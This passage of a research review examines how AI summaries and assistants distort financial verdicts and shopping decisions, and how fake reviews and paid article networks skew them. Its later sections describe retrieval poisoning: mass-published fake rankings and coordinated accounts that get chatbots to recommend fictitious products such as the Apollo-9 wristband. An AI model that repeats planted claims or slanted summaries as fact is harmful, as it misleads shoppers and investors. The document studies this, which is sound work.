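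Most of the flips in the filings were probably smaller than the 0.4 in the example. If they had all been that large, they would account for 0.126 of the average distance of 0.153. The remaining summaries would have moved the probabilities by only about 0.04 on average, slightly less than rereading did. Many flips may therefore have happened when neutral and another label had nearly equal probabilities. A trading agent that acts on the top label would still respond to a small change that a careful investor might ignore.

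### The missing caveats

To find out what the summaries had left out, Lee and colleagues used a language model to split the documents into single facts and label each one as headline, context or, if it was neither, boilerplate. A headline fact carries the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. A context fact changes how to read a headline fact, for example by giving a comparison, a cause or a warning.

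Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. The summaries averaged about two context facts in 20 bullets, compared with about five at the original proportion. The earnings calls were shorter and lost much less context, which fits their lower flip rate.

That alone doesn't show that the missing context caused the flips, because summaries of complicated filings might be more likely both to omit context and to flip the verdict. The researchers therefore took the summaries that had flipped a verdict, added back the missing context facts and had the decision model read them again. This restored the original verdict for 37% of the flipped filings. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts from the same filing restored it for only 16% to 19%. For earnings calls, the figures were 33% with the context facts and 19% to 27% with the other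 facts.

Adding any extra text would therefore have produced about half of the 37%, and the restored context accounts for the rest. Nearly two-thirds of the flipped filings kept their changed verdict even with the context restored, so lost caveats are an important cause, but there must be others.

The instructions probably made the loss worse by requiring the summarising model to put exactly one fact in each bullet. A sales figure and the reason it wouldn't last then needed separate bullets, so the model could keep the figure and drop the reason. An ordinary paragraph could have kept them in one sentence. Telling the model to include the qualifiers lowered the flip rate, but only to about a fifth.

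In one Lockheed Martin earnings call, management described Golden Dome, a planned American missile-defence system, as an opportunity it could not yet quantify. The company had also taken charges on older helicopter and missile programmes, and management warned that it couldn't rule out further problems. GPT-5.4-mini's summary presented munitions and Golden Dome as the main new upside and left out the warning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's summary kept both qualifications. Gemini's verdict was neutral after the full transcript and after DeepSeek's summary, but bullish after GPT-5.4-mini's. Both summarising models had received the instructions that asked for qualifiers.

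On average, summaries of the same document by two different models led to the same verdict only 75% of the time. Some of that disagreement is ordinary variation, as the decision models also changed their verdict on about 10% of rereadings. But some models' summaries tended to push verdicts towards bearish and others towards bullish, and an investor who uses only one assistant would have no way to notice its tilt.

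### Does a flip make the decision worse?

A flip means only that the summary changed the verdict, and the original verdict may have been wrong. If the model's verdict on the full filing is little better than a guess, as GPT-5's ratings were in Hu and Zhao's test, changing it may not lose the investor any money.

Lee and colleagues have some evidence that the losses matter. They tried the summaries in a commercial forecasting product for institutional investors and measured how well its predictions ranked the next quarter's returns. Their reported percentages imply that the ranking score fell by about an eighth when ordinary summaries replaced the original documents. A more careful summarising method scored 8.3% higher than the originals, so shortening a document can apparently improve predictions as well as worsen them. However, the comparison covers only three quarters, and the paper reports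 the changes without the scores, so it's hard to know how much money investors would make or lose as a result.

### People who read a summary instead of a review

The most widely reported evidence on human readers comes from *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025). The study used six fairly small or old models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemma-3-27B, to summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.4% of cases.

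That figure is an average over reviews and interviews. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, gives it as the figure for reviews, but the models' results average about 22% for reviews and 30% for interviews. Some of these changes may be labelling errors. When Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews, its label matched the customer's star rating 92% of the time.

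Each summary covered a single review and could change its tone without inventing facts. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes a Samsung tablet review that began with praise, then described the limited storage, bad connections and weak battery, and ended with the customer returning the tablet. The summary mentioned the storage but presented the problems as minor drawbacks to weigh against the tablet's strengths.

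The models also tended to favour the start of a text. In 10.1% of cases, the summary was noticeably more similar to the first third of the original than to the middle third. Gemma-3-27B had the highest rate for reviews, at 23.7%, although it was the largest of the open models. This could be a problem for reviews like the tablet one, where the complaints come late.

ScienceBlog also reports that the models tend to make reviews more positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives the direction of the changes for four of the models, and the picture there is different:

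| Model | Tone changed | Became less favourable | Became more favourable | Became fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 7.3% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 23.8% | 10.7% | 3.8% |

The figures are shares of all review summaries, and the last column counts a subset of the summaries in the column before it. For three of the models, about as many summaries were more positive than the original review as were less positive. Phi-3-mini's summaries were less positive more than twice as often as they were more positive. Most reviews are positive to begin with, so more of them can be made less positive, and a negative review might still be more likely than a positive one to change.

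Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, found that TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels scored as more positive than the customer reviews. On a scale from −1 to +1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, with the largest gaps for hotels that had low ratings or few reviews. The method may exaggerate the difference, because the scoring program adds up the positive and negative words in a text and pushes the total towards the ends of the scale. A faithful summary with four compliments and one complaint could therefore score close to +1, while four glowing reviews and one furious one would average much less.

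### The 32% figure

Alessa and colleagues then tested whether a changed tone affects what people buy. They showed 70 people either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or summaries of those reviews. People chose the product 83.7% of the time after reading a summary and 52.3% of the time after reading an original review, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. Those who read summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

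The "32% more likely" to buy in the paper's abstract is the difference between the rounded figures of 84% and 52%, so it is in percentage points. In relative terms, people were about 60% more likely to choose the product.

However, Alessa and colleagues explain in their reply to the paper's reviewers that the experiment used only summaries in which the model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. Only about 4% of review summaries from the four models in the table had this error. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points and the others had no effect, reading a summary would raise purchases by a little over one point on average. The 32-point figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much a badly wrong summary can raise purchases, but a poor estimate of the average effect of summaries.

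The experiment also lacked a useful control, a faithful summary of the same review. It compared positively slanted summaries with original reviews, so part of the effect may come from the summaries being shorter and tidier. ScienceBlog describes the task as a choice between two manufacturers. If so, 52% is close to an even split, and the 84% measures how often people chose a product with a slanted summary over a rival, not how many would have bought one at all.

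One reviewer also objected that human summarisers might change the tone just as often. Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study can't rule this out, but replied that nobody could hire enough people to summarise reviews on that scale.

### Where the summary appears

Amazon shows an AI summary above its customer reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the summary's position matters. They showed 278 American adults four products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Each person imagined buying the product for a friend and rated, on five-point scales, their opinion of it and how likely they were to buy it. Participants gave both ratings after reading the product description, and again after reading an AI summary and after reading a set of four customer reviews.

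Some people always saw the summary first, and others always saw the reviews first. The summaries and the reviews could each be positive or negative, and each person saw all four combinations. To make the two versions of a summary comparable, Wang and colleagues took Amazon's own text and reversed its judgements by hand, changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use", for instance.

Their statistical model gives the following average changes in opinion, in points on the five-point scale. All of them are in the direction of the summary's tone:

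| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |

A summary had about twice as much effect when it came before the customer reviews as when it came after them. The reviews moved opinions about equally in either position. When the two disagreed, the reviews moved people about 0.7 points more than the summary did. So a misleading summary at the top of the page does the most damage to shoppers who never scroll down to the reviews.

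Negative summaries may look stronger than they are. People who already like a product after reading its description have much more room to lower their rating on a five-point scale than to raise it. The reversed summaries were also more extreme than Amazon's usual ones, and participants didn't spend any money.

Participants often didn't realise how much the summaries had affected them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews only 15.6% of the time, but the summary changed their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases. Telling people to distrust AI might not help much, because these people already preferred the reviews.

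### Leaving out the weaknesses

A field experiment on a car-shopping site in Asia comes closer to real decisions. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, randomly assigned 152,634 users to see different review summaries, or none, between November 2024 and August 2025. Some summaries listed a car's strengths and weaknesses, and others only its strengths. Some were labeled as written by AI or by a human editor. The cars cost about $62,000 on average.

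| Summary | Asked for a consultation | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 2.5% | 70 |
| Strengths only, no label | 2.7% | 85 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, AI label | 3.0% | 38 |
| Strengths only, AI label | 2.5% | 87 |

Each group had about 22,000 people. Without a label, leaving out the weaknesses made no clear difference to sales, since the gap between 70 and 85 purchases could easily be chance. With the AI label, people who saw only strengths bought more than twice as many cars as people who also saw weaknesses. Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers took the weaknesses more seriously because they believed the AI had processed many reviews. If so, a seller has more to gain from removing the weaknesses when shoppers think an AI wrote the summary.

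### Summaries that feed other summaries

Many assistants summarise more than once. ChatGPT may base a recommendation on model-written summaries of reviews, and Lu and Zhang's forecasting systems summarised news articles before estimating a probability. The filings study measured only one step, from the full document to the bullets. If a second summary independently flipped verdicts at the same rate as the first, the final verdict would differ from the original on 43% to 53% of filings, depending on how many of the second flips cancelled the first. The true figure is probably lower, because a 20-bullet summary contains fewer caveats to omit than the full document.

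A model at the end of such a chain can't recover what an earlier step dropped unless it goes back to the source. Summarizing may also remove signs that a source is unreliable. Three similarly worded reviews from new accounts might look suspicious on a product page, but a summary may turn them into "several customers praise the battery". Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's summaries overrepresent fake reviews because fakes resemble one another and so look like a common theme.

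None of these experiments gave a model a summary that a seller or stock promoter had slanted on purpose. The summarising models in the filings study had no stake in the company, and their errors went in both directions. Someone who owns the shares could choose 20 true facts that all favour buying. Such a summary would probably change at least as many verdicts in the owner's favour as an accidentally slanted one, but nobody has measured how many. The reversed Amazon summaries and the strengths-only car summaries give some idea of the effect on people, although the Amazon summaries contained false statements and the car summaries came from the site itself.

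## Market data on Amazon's review summaries

In the experiments on summaries, researchers chose the texts that the models summarised, whereas Amazon's summaries cover whatever customers, and people posing as customers, have written about a product. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argue that the way Amazon produces these summaries gives a fake review more influence than an honest one. They studied real product pages and sales records, so their evidence is closer to everyday shopping than an experiment is, but it's harder to tell what caused what.

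### How the summaries work

Amazon introduced the summaries on 14 August 2023. A product page shows a short paragraph headed "Customers say", followed by up to eight keywords, such as "ease of use". Each keyword has a mark, which Amazon says is green if most comments on that feature are positive, orange if most are negative and grey otherwise.

Zhai and Ching describe three steps. Software first extracts the most frequent keywords from a product's reviews. For each keyword, it then scores the reviews that mention it as positive or negative about that keyword and combines the scores into the mark. Finally, a small language model turns the keywords and their sentiments into a paragraph.

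Unlike an average star rating, which counts every rating once, this system counts a review once for each keyword it mentions and leaves out reviews that mention none.

Summarising the points that reviews mention most often favours fake reviews. People paid to praise a blender they have barely used will tend to write the same things, such as that it's powerful, easy to clean and good value. A real customer is more likely to write about something particular, such as whether it fits under the kitchen cupboards. Sellers also ask paid reviewers for long, enthusiastic reviews, which have room for more keywords.

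A hypothetical product has 100 reviews, including 20 fakes that are all positive. Of the 80 real reviews, 60% are positive, so 68% of all the reviews are positive. If 80% of the fakes mention the keywords but only 30% of the real reviews do, the summary draws on 16 fakes and 24 real reviews. Fakes make up 20% of all the reviews but 40% of the summary's input, and the share of positive reviews rises from 68% overall to 76% in that input.

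### How much more often fakes mention the keywords

Zhai and Ching measured the difference using archived Amazon reviews that the marketing professor Brett Hollenbeck had compiled from earlier research. They classed a review as fake if a suspected fake reviewer had given five stars to a product whose seller had probably bought reviews.

| | Fake reviews | Other reviews | Other five-star reviews |
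|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 61 words | 45 words | 40 words |
| Tone, from 1 to 5 | 4.66 | not given | 4.57 |
| Similarity to each other | 0.203 | 0.174 | 0.189 |
| Share that fit a common theme | 50% | 42% | 44% |

The similarity score compares the meanings of reviews of the same product, and would be 1 if they were identical.

These themes came from the researchers' own software. A revised draft, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (April 2026), instead counts mentions of the keywords that Amazon displays. Fake reviews mentioned 0.40 keywords on average, compared with 0.21 for other reviews and 0.26 for other five-star reviews. The fakes in that sample were only a third longer than the other five-star reviews but mentioned 55% more keywords, so length can't explain all of the difference.

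The measured differences are smaller than the one in the invented example. With the April figures, fake reviews would make up 32% of the input for the example product, and positive sentiment would rise to 73%. With the January figures for common themes, positive sentiment would rise only to 69%.

The mark would be green in all of these cases. Amplification changes a mark only when opinions are fairly evenly divided. If 35% of the real reviewers liked the product's battery, for example, 48% of all reviews would be positive about it. Weighting the fakes by the April figures would raise that to 56%, enough for a green mark.

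### Which products have fake reviews?

In September 2025, Zhai and Ching collected 16,921 products from the first pages of Amazon's results for 163 popular searches. They couldn't see which reviews were fake, so they relied on three proxies:

- **Amazon-sold products.** Amazon itself sold about 30% of the products, and earlier research found that it almost never buys fake reviews for them.
- **Low credibility grades.** RateBud, a commercial website, grades how trustworthy a product's reviews look. Zhai and Ching treated grades C to F as suspect, which covers 1,888 products.
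- **Known buyers of fake reviews.** Earlier researchers had identified these products by 2022, but Amazon had removed about 36% of their fakes by 2023.

The second proxy is weaker than it sounds because about 70% of the suspect products have a C grade. A C means "good" on RateBud's scale, and Zhai and Ching themselves call it somewhat ambiguous.

Amazon displays how many reviews mention each keyword, so the researchers could use those counts to test their theory. Suspect products had 0.74 keyword mentions per review, compared with 0.40 for the rest. Products from other sellers had 0.45, compared with 0.33 for those sold by Amazon.

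The April draft spells out the assumption needed to read these gaps as evidence about fakes, which is that honest reviews mention equally many keywords whatever the product. If so:

gap in mentions per review = gap in the share of fakes × (mentions per fake − mentions per real review)

The researchers' figures fit this equation badly. After they adjusted for product category and search page, suspect products still had 0.22 more mentions per review than others. Fake and real reviews differed by 0.19 mentions, or 0.24 under a looser test of what counts as a mention. To explain that gap between products, even under the looser test, the share of reviews that are fake would have to be about 90 percentage points higher on suspect products than on others. Alma Economics estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in three common product categories were fake. Unless Amazon's software finds far more keywords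 in fake reviews than the researchers' software did, much of the gap must come from other differences between the products.

### More favourable summaries

Zhai and Ching then compared the tone of the summaries. They scored each keyword 1 for positive, 0 for neutral or −1 for negative, and averaged the scores. They also had GPT-4.1 read each paragraph and estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how highly customers would think of the product.

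| Comparison | Keywords (−1 to 1) | Paragraph (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon-sold products, against all others | −0.044 | −0.074 |
| Suspect products, against others not sold by Amazon | +0.042 | +0.095 |
| Known buyers of fake reviews, against the main sample | +0.026 | +0.032 |

All these differences are statistically significant and remain after controlling for the products' ratings, number of reviews and category. The first two comparisons cover only products on the same page of search results.

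These differences are small, though. With eight keywords per product, changing one keyword from neutral to positive on about a third of products would produce a gap of 0.044.

To test whether fake reviews were responsible, the researchers looked at expensive products. Sellers usually refund the product's price to paid reviewers, so a fake review costs more for a $300 product than for a $20 one. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) says such deals are still common and describes sellers seeking five-star reviews in return for free products or commissions. If fakes cause the difference in tone between Amazon-sold products and the rest, it should shrink as prices rise. Among products over $100, it disappeared.

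This is the paper's best evidence that fakes matter, because many other differences between Amazon and its competitors should also affect expensive products. But it isn't decisive. The researchers applied this test only to the Amazon-sold proxy and dropped the controls for category and search page. Expensive products may also differ in other ways, such as brand recognition. And a fake can be worth more to the seller of an expensive product, since each extra sale brings in more money.

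Fake reviews could be responsible even if keyword counting is not. Amazon notes in its launch announcement that customers have been able to leave a star rating without writing anything since 2019. The summaries use only written reviews, and paid reviewers normally write one. Fakes would therefore weigh more in a summary than in the star average, even if the system counted every written review equally.

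The comparison also can't show which group's summaries are wrong. Jon Elder, who runs a consulting firm for Amazon sellers, complained in The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023) that it's unfair when a summary presents a handful of negative comments as a consistent theme. If that happens more to honest sellers, suspect products will look better by comparison even if their own summaries aren't inflated. Quan and Shen found that TripAdvisor's summaries flatter hotels with few reviews or low ratings. A similar bias at Amazon could also explain the difference, although Zhai and Ching's controls for ratings and review numbers should remove much of that effect.

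### What happened to sales

Amazon ranks products by sales within a category, with 1 as the best seller. Zhai and Ching obtained daily ranks from 2022 to 2024 and estimated:

log(rank) = β × (in the group) × (after August 2023) + product effect + date effect

The product effect removes lasting differences between products, and the date effect removes changes that affect every product on the same day, such as a holiday. β then measures how much more the group's ranks changed than other products' ranks did, with a positive β meaning a worse rank.

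| Group | β | Change in rank | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-sold products | 0.103 | 11% worse | 1% to 22% worse |
| Suspect products, grades C to F | −0.227 | 20% better | 6% to 33% better |
| Suspect products, grades D to F | 0.167 | 18% worse | 34% better to 111% worse |

These estimates compare products in the same category and on the same page of search results. A suspect product ranked 10,000th would have moved up to about 8,000th, relative to similar products. The estimates measure changes in rank, not how many more units were sold.

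The last row, from the paper's appendix, is a serious problem. If fakes caused the improvement, it should be at least as large among the products with the worst grades. Instead, the estimate changes direction when the C products no longer count as suspect, so the main result depends on products whose reviews RateBud rates as good. Zhai and Ching call the appendix result largely consistent with the main result, which is hard to accept. But it doesn't refute their theory, because few products have the worst grades and the interval is wide enough to include a 20% improvement.

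As another check, the researchers measured how often Amazon was the featured seller, since several sellers can share one Amazon page. Their estimate implies that going from never to always featuring Amazon made a product's rank 71% worse after August 2023, or 47% worse in the April draft. A slightly less flattering summary is unlikely to cause such a large drop, so Amazon-sold products were probably falling in rank for other reasons too.

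### Other explanations for the change

Zhai and Ching answer such doubts mainly by pointing to the timing. Month by month, the groups' ranks showed no significant difference in trend before August 2023 and began to diverge afterwards. This makes a long-running decline of Amazon-sold products a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out another cause that began around the same time.

Amazon introduced the summaries gradually, starting with some mobile shoppers in the United States, so most customers wouldn't have seen one in August 2023, the month the analysis treats as the start for every product. Chatbots were also making fake reviews cheaper in this period, which could have helped dishonest sellers with or without summaries. Hollenbeck made that point in Marketplace's *Can AI product review summaries help us make better purchase decisions* (2023) and predicted that sellers would immediately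 try to manipulate the summaries. If they did so by buying more fake reviews, the summaries would have changed what sellers did as well as how Amazon weighted existing reviews.

The choice of products could also create a misleading pattern. Zhai and Ching selected products that appeared on the first pages of search results in 2025, then looked back at their sales. A little-known product had to do well in the meantime to appear there, while an established one could slip somewhat and still be included. RateBud's grades also depend partly on how quickly reviews arrive, so a product whose sales took off in 2024 would gain reviews quickly and might get a worse grade as a result.

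Cheap products with inflated summaries could take customers from expensive ones, so the researchers didn't repeat the price check for sales. They also didn't report whether the products with the most flattering summaries gained the most. About 14% of the products in the April sample had no summary. Comparing suspect products with and without summaries would be another useful test, though an imperfect one, because products without summaries tend to have few reviews.

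Amazon could answer the question much better by comparing shoppers who saw the summaries during the gradual launch with similar shoppers who didn't. Outsiders may soon find it hard to repeat even the existing analysis. Amazon has started limiting access to reviews to stop bots from collecting them, according to Android Authority's *Amazon's fight against data-scraping bots is hiding reviews from real users* (2026).

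### What outsiders know about the system

The three-step account is based on Amazon's public statements. HKU SPACE's *Going beyond AI assistants*, a repost of an article by Amazon engineers, confirms that older machine-learning methods extract keywords and score sentiment while small language models write the text. Zhai and Ching reasonably infer from the way the feature works that the system ignores reviews without a keyword, but the article doesn't mention this.

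Amazon also says its summaries use a trusted set of reviews from verified purchases. The purchase requirement excludes few paid reviewers, because they usually buy the product. But if "trusted" means Amazon also leaves out reviews it suspects are fake, the summaries may draw on fewer fake reviews than the product page contains. The keyword counts that Zhai and Ching took from Amazon's pages reflect any such filtering, but don't show which reviews Amazon removed.

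### Would a more accurate summariser help?

Zhai and Ching claim that making the current algorithms more accurate would worsen the bias. They attribute the problem to the system's goal, which is to find what reviews have in common and does not require checking whether the reviewers are real customers. A more accurate version would group "simple to set up" and "ready in minutes" under the same theme, and so would pick up more of the generic praise in fake reviews. It would also capture their enthusiastic tone more faithfully.

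The researchers didn't test this claim, and some of their results weigh against it. When they loosened the test for a keyword mention to catch more paraphrases, mentions rose from 0.40 to 0.59 per fake and from 0.21 to 0.35 per real review. Each fake then counted for 1.7 times as much as a real review, down from 1.9. In the January paper, software designed specifically to compare meanings placed 67% of fakes and 63% of other reviews in common themes, a narrower gap than the original 50% and 42%.

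A looser test isn't necessarily more accurate, but these results suggest that better software could reduce the extra weight on fakes by recognising what real customers have in common despite their varied wording. At best, the software would give each fake the same weight as a real review. The invented product's summary would then be 68% positive, although only 60% of its real customers liked it.

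## Field tests and audits of assistants in public use

Zhai and Ching studied real product pages on Amazon, but they couldn't tell which reviews were fake. Journalists and marketers have avoided that problem by inventing a product, publishing pages about it and asking public assistants what to buy. If an assistant recommends the product, those pages are almost certainly the reason, because nobody else has written about it. Other investigators start from the pages and shops that assistants cite and try to find out who is behind them.

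### A wristband that existed only on the web

On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) aired an item on the sale of places in AI recommendations as part of its annual consumer-rights show. In a demonstration for CCTV's reporters, an industry insider took a single afternoon to invent a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, according to China Media Project (2026). TechRepublic's *China Probe* describes a program that automatically published large numbers of expert reviews, rankings and customer comments about the wristband. Two chatbots, which CCTV didn't name, then listed the Apollo-9 among their top choices for a smart health bracelet.

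The insider had given the fictional Apollo-9 wristband features that no real device could have. Many shoppers would have noticed this, but a chatbot repeated the features as selling points, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). A day after the show, some users were still getting recommendations for the wristband, although most chatbots later said it wasn't real.

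That correction is weak evidence that assistants would correct themselves about ordinary fakes. After the broadcast, they could find many news pages calling the Apollo-9 a hoax, but very few fake products get that much attention.

The demonstration also can't show how often the trick works, since broadcasters show the attempts that succeed. A Chinese market research firm put the country's GEO industry at almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025, up 67% in a year, though that presumably includes honest services. The Star also mentions a boiler maker in Qingdao that bought a six-month GEO package and topped several assistants' lists of recommended boilers. However, the company was real and may have ranked well without the package.

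### Tracing a network from two paid articles

*GEOHunter*, which researchers at UCLA and Georgia Tech released in November 2026, measures one such operation in detail. The researchers began by paying a commercial vendor for two articles promoting a fictitious company. One account on the video platform Bilibili and another on the news platform 360kuai published the articles. These were the only two accounts the researchers knew for certain carried paid articles.

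They found the rest by following the clients. Software read an account's other headlines and picked out the brands it seemed to be promoting. The researchers then searched the platforms for the rarer names, since few ordinary writers would mention an obscure brand of liver tablets, and looked at every other account that had used one in a headline. They accepted an account into the network if it was still active in 2025 or later and did at least one of these things:

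- promoted several clients
- shared a headline about a client, or a very similar one, with another account
- posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts

The accepted accounts supplied more brand names, and the search continued until it rarely turned up anyone new.

The researchers identified 3,755 accounts on Bilibili, 360kuai and Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu. They collected articles from 2,016 of these accounts and excluded 31 that were genuine news outlets. The remaining 1,985 had published 466,357 inferred placements, articles that the researchers classed as paid promotion.

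Both figures are less certain than they look, because only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the headline. The researchers labeled the rest using the headline's format, the account's history or a text classifier. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels.

The check on the accounts is weaker. The test sample had 72 accounts, 65 from the network and seven ordinary ones. The rule accepted 60 of the network accounts and five of the ordinary ones, a precision of 92.3%. Accepting every account would have given a precision of 90.3%. Some of the 1,985 accounts may therefore belong to unconnected writers or a rival vendor.

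The researchers call their counts lower bounds because their search missed accounts. They estimate that it found about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts it could have reached. But the counts also include wrongly accepted accounts, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

### What the network sells

Consumer goods account for 36% of placements for the network's lesser-known clients, health products for 17%, financial services for 14%, and beauty and education for 13% each. The financial clients include lenders, a cryptocurrency business and a stock-advice service. Following a bad recommendation for one of these could cost a user far more than buying a bad beauty product.

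The main format is a ranked list that answers a shopper's question and puts the client first. The researchers also count as lists placements whose headlines ask which brand to choose. Lists, so defined, grew from 16% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. Most of the increase came from new accounts. Among accounts active in both years, the typical share of lists rose only from 7% to 10%.

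The timing suggests that vendors were writing for assistants, and the small audience supports this. The median Bilibili account in the network has nine followers, so its articles can reach many people only through a search engine or an assistant.

The accounts also work together. One campaign for a bicycle brand used 188 accounts to publish 1,185 placements between June 2024 and September 2026. When linked accounts copied an article from one platform to another, the copy typically appeared about half an hour later. An assistant that retrieves several of these pages may treat them as independent sources that agree. In Lu and Zhang's forecasting experiment, five false articles changed considerably more forecasts than one did.

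### Who cites the network's articles

In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants ten shopping questions, usually three times each, to see how much of this material reaches users. For the nine questions about product and service categories, they tried to trace every cited page back to the network. They couldn't always tell where a page had come from, so they counted in three ways.

Suppose an account in the network publishes a ranking of liver tablets on Bilibili. If an assistant cites that page, the page meets the strict test, which requires the author to be a network account. If the assistant instead cites a copy on a news portal, the copy fails the strict test but meets the extended test, which also accepts matching headlines and bylines. A pharmacist's independent review that mentions the same tablets meets only the broad test, which accepts any page naming the client.

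Of the 1,580 cited pages the researchers could retrieve, 4.5% met the strict test, 7.2% the extended test and 20% the broad test. The strict test misses copies and the broad test includes honest coverage, so the network's real share is probably between 4.5% and 20%.

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
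| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | not scored | not scored |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

The last two columns come from a separate set of questions.

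Wenxin cited about 60 of the roughly 70 pages that met the strict test, while only about 1% of the pages cited by the other eight assistants met it. Baidu runs both Wenxin and Baijiahao, the platform that supplied 27% of Wenxin's citations. ChatGPT cited no pages that met the strict or extended test, so the paper's statement that all nine assistants cite the network's articles holds only under the broad test.

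The selection of models also limits the results. The researchers tested ChatGPT and Gemini through programming interfaces, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were all old by October 2026. They couldn't test Doubao, China's most popular assistant, because it blocks access from abroad.

### Being named is not proof of influence

In a second test, the researchers chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked eight assistants one question about each client's category, asking each question three times. Of the 334 answers they scored, 52% named the client and 68% named the leading brand in the category.

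The test can't show that the placements were the reason little-known brands came so close to the leaders. That would require knowing how often the assistants named these brands before the campaigns, or how often they name similar brands that never paid for articles. A company that can afford years of promotion may also have satisfied customers and genuine press coverage. The gap between clients and leaders is also uncertain because the test used only 14 questions. It could plausibly be anywhere from 37 points in the leaders' favour to 7 in the clients'.

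In the first round of questions, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited at least one page mentioning it, and in 15% of other answers. This is consistent with assistants taking names from the pages they read, but a popular brand would appear in both the pages and the answers anyway.

In contrast to the first result, clients that published more were no more likely to appear in the answers, and a separate test of 40 other clients also found no relationship. A vendor's promise that more articles will bring more recommendations therefore looks doubtful. A few pages in good positions may be enough, since Luo and Chen found that a polluted page had far more effect in first place than lower down. Alternatively, many of the placements may have no effect.

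### Claims that reappear in answers

An unusual claim is easier to trace than a brand's name, which could reach an answer by many routes. The bicycle campaign used a ranking that placed its client first among manufacturers. Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of three answers, citing pages that carried it. Gemini repeated the claim from one of the network's Bilibili articles. Google AI Overviews placed an established rival first and attributed the client's top ranking to commercial promotion, which shows that an assistant can sometimes detect such a campaign.

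Assistants also did fairly well when an official record contradicted the promotion. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice client was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that regulators had penalised it. Across the questions about this client and a face-mask brand, 18% of answers cited a network article defending the company. Investors may therefore get a useful warning if they ask about a firm's reputation, but may not if they ask only for a list of good firms.

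When the researchers asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network promotes.

The number of Bilibili accounts publishing the network's placements each month didn't fall after the March broadcast, but the articles changed. The share of placements with headlines announcing a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with headlines phrased as a shopper's question rose from 14% to 22%. The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until early September, then suddenly switched to other formats. Some of the new articles called rankings or AI answers misleading, then gave the brand's supposedly real standing.

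The switch came at about the same time as a regulator's warning about GEO marketing. Vendors may have been trying to avoid attention, or their clients may have wanted something different. Either way, a filter designed to catch ranked lists would have become much less useful within a few months.

### The paperweight company

Ahrefs, which sells marketing software, tested whether assistants would present made-up stories about a nonexistent company as fact. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) describes creating a website for a fictitious maker of luxury paperweights. An AI model wrote 56 questions about the company, most of them based on false assumptions, such as which celebrity had endorsed the paperweights. Makosiewicz put the questions to eight AI products, first with only the website online.

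In the second round, the website also had a page of official answers denying various rumours. Makosiewicz published three false accounts of the company on a blog, Reddit and Medium. The accounts contradicted each other and the official page.

| Assistant | With the website alone | After the three false accounts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (two versions) | 53 or 54 of 56 answers correct | Repeated false claims in under 7% of answers |
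| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Said the brand didn't exist | Said the brand didn't exist |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Often doubted that the brand existed | Repeated false claims in nearly 40% of answers |
| Google AI Mode | Often doubted that the brand existed | Adopted the Medium and Reddit stories |
| Perplexity | Wrong in about 40% of answers | Repeated false claims in nearly 40% of answers |
| Grok 4 | Mixed correct answers with inventions | Repeated false claims as facts |
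| Copilot | Accepted many of the false assumptions | Blended the three accounts |

The Medium article was the most effective. It looked like an investigation and corrected some of the other false claims, which may have made its own fabrications more believable. Gemini went from doubting the company's existence to describing its workshop.

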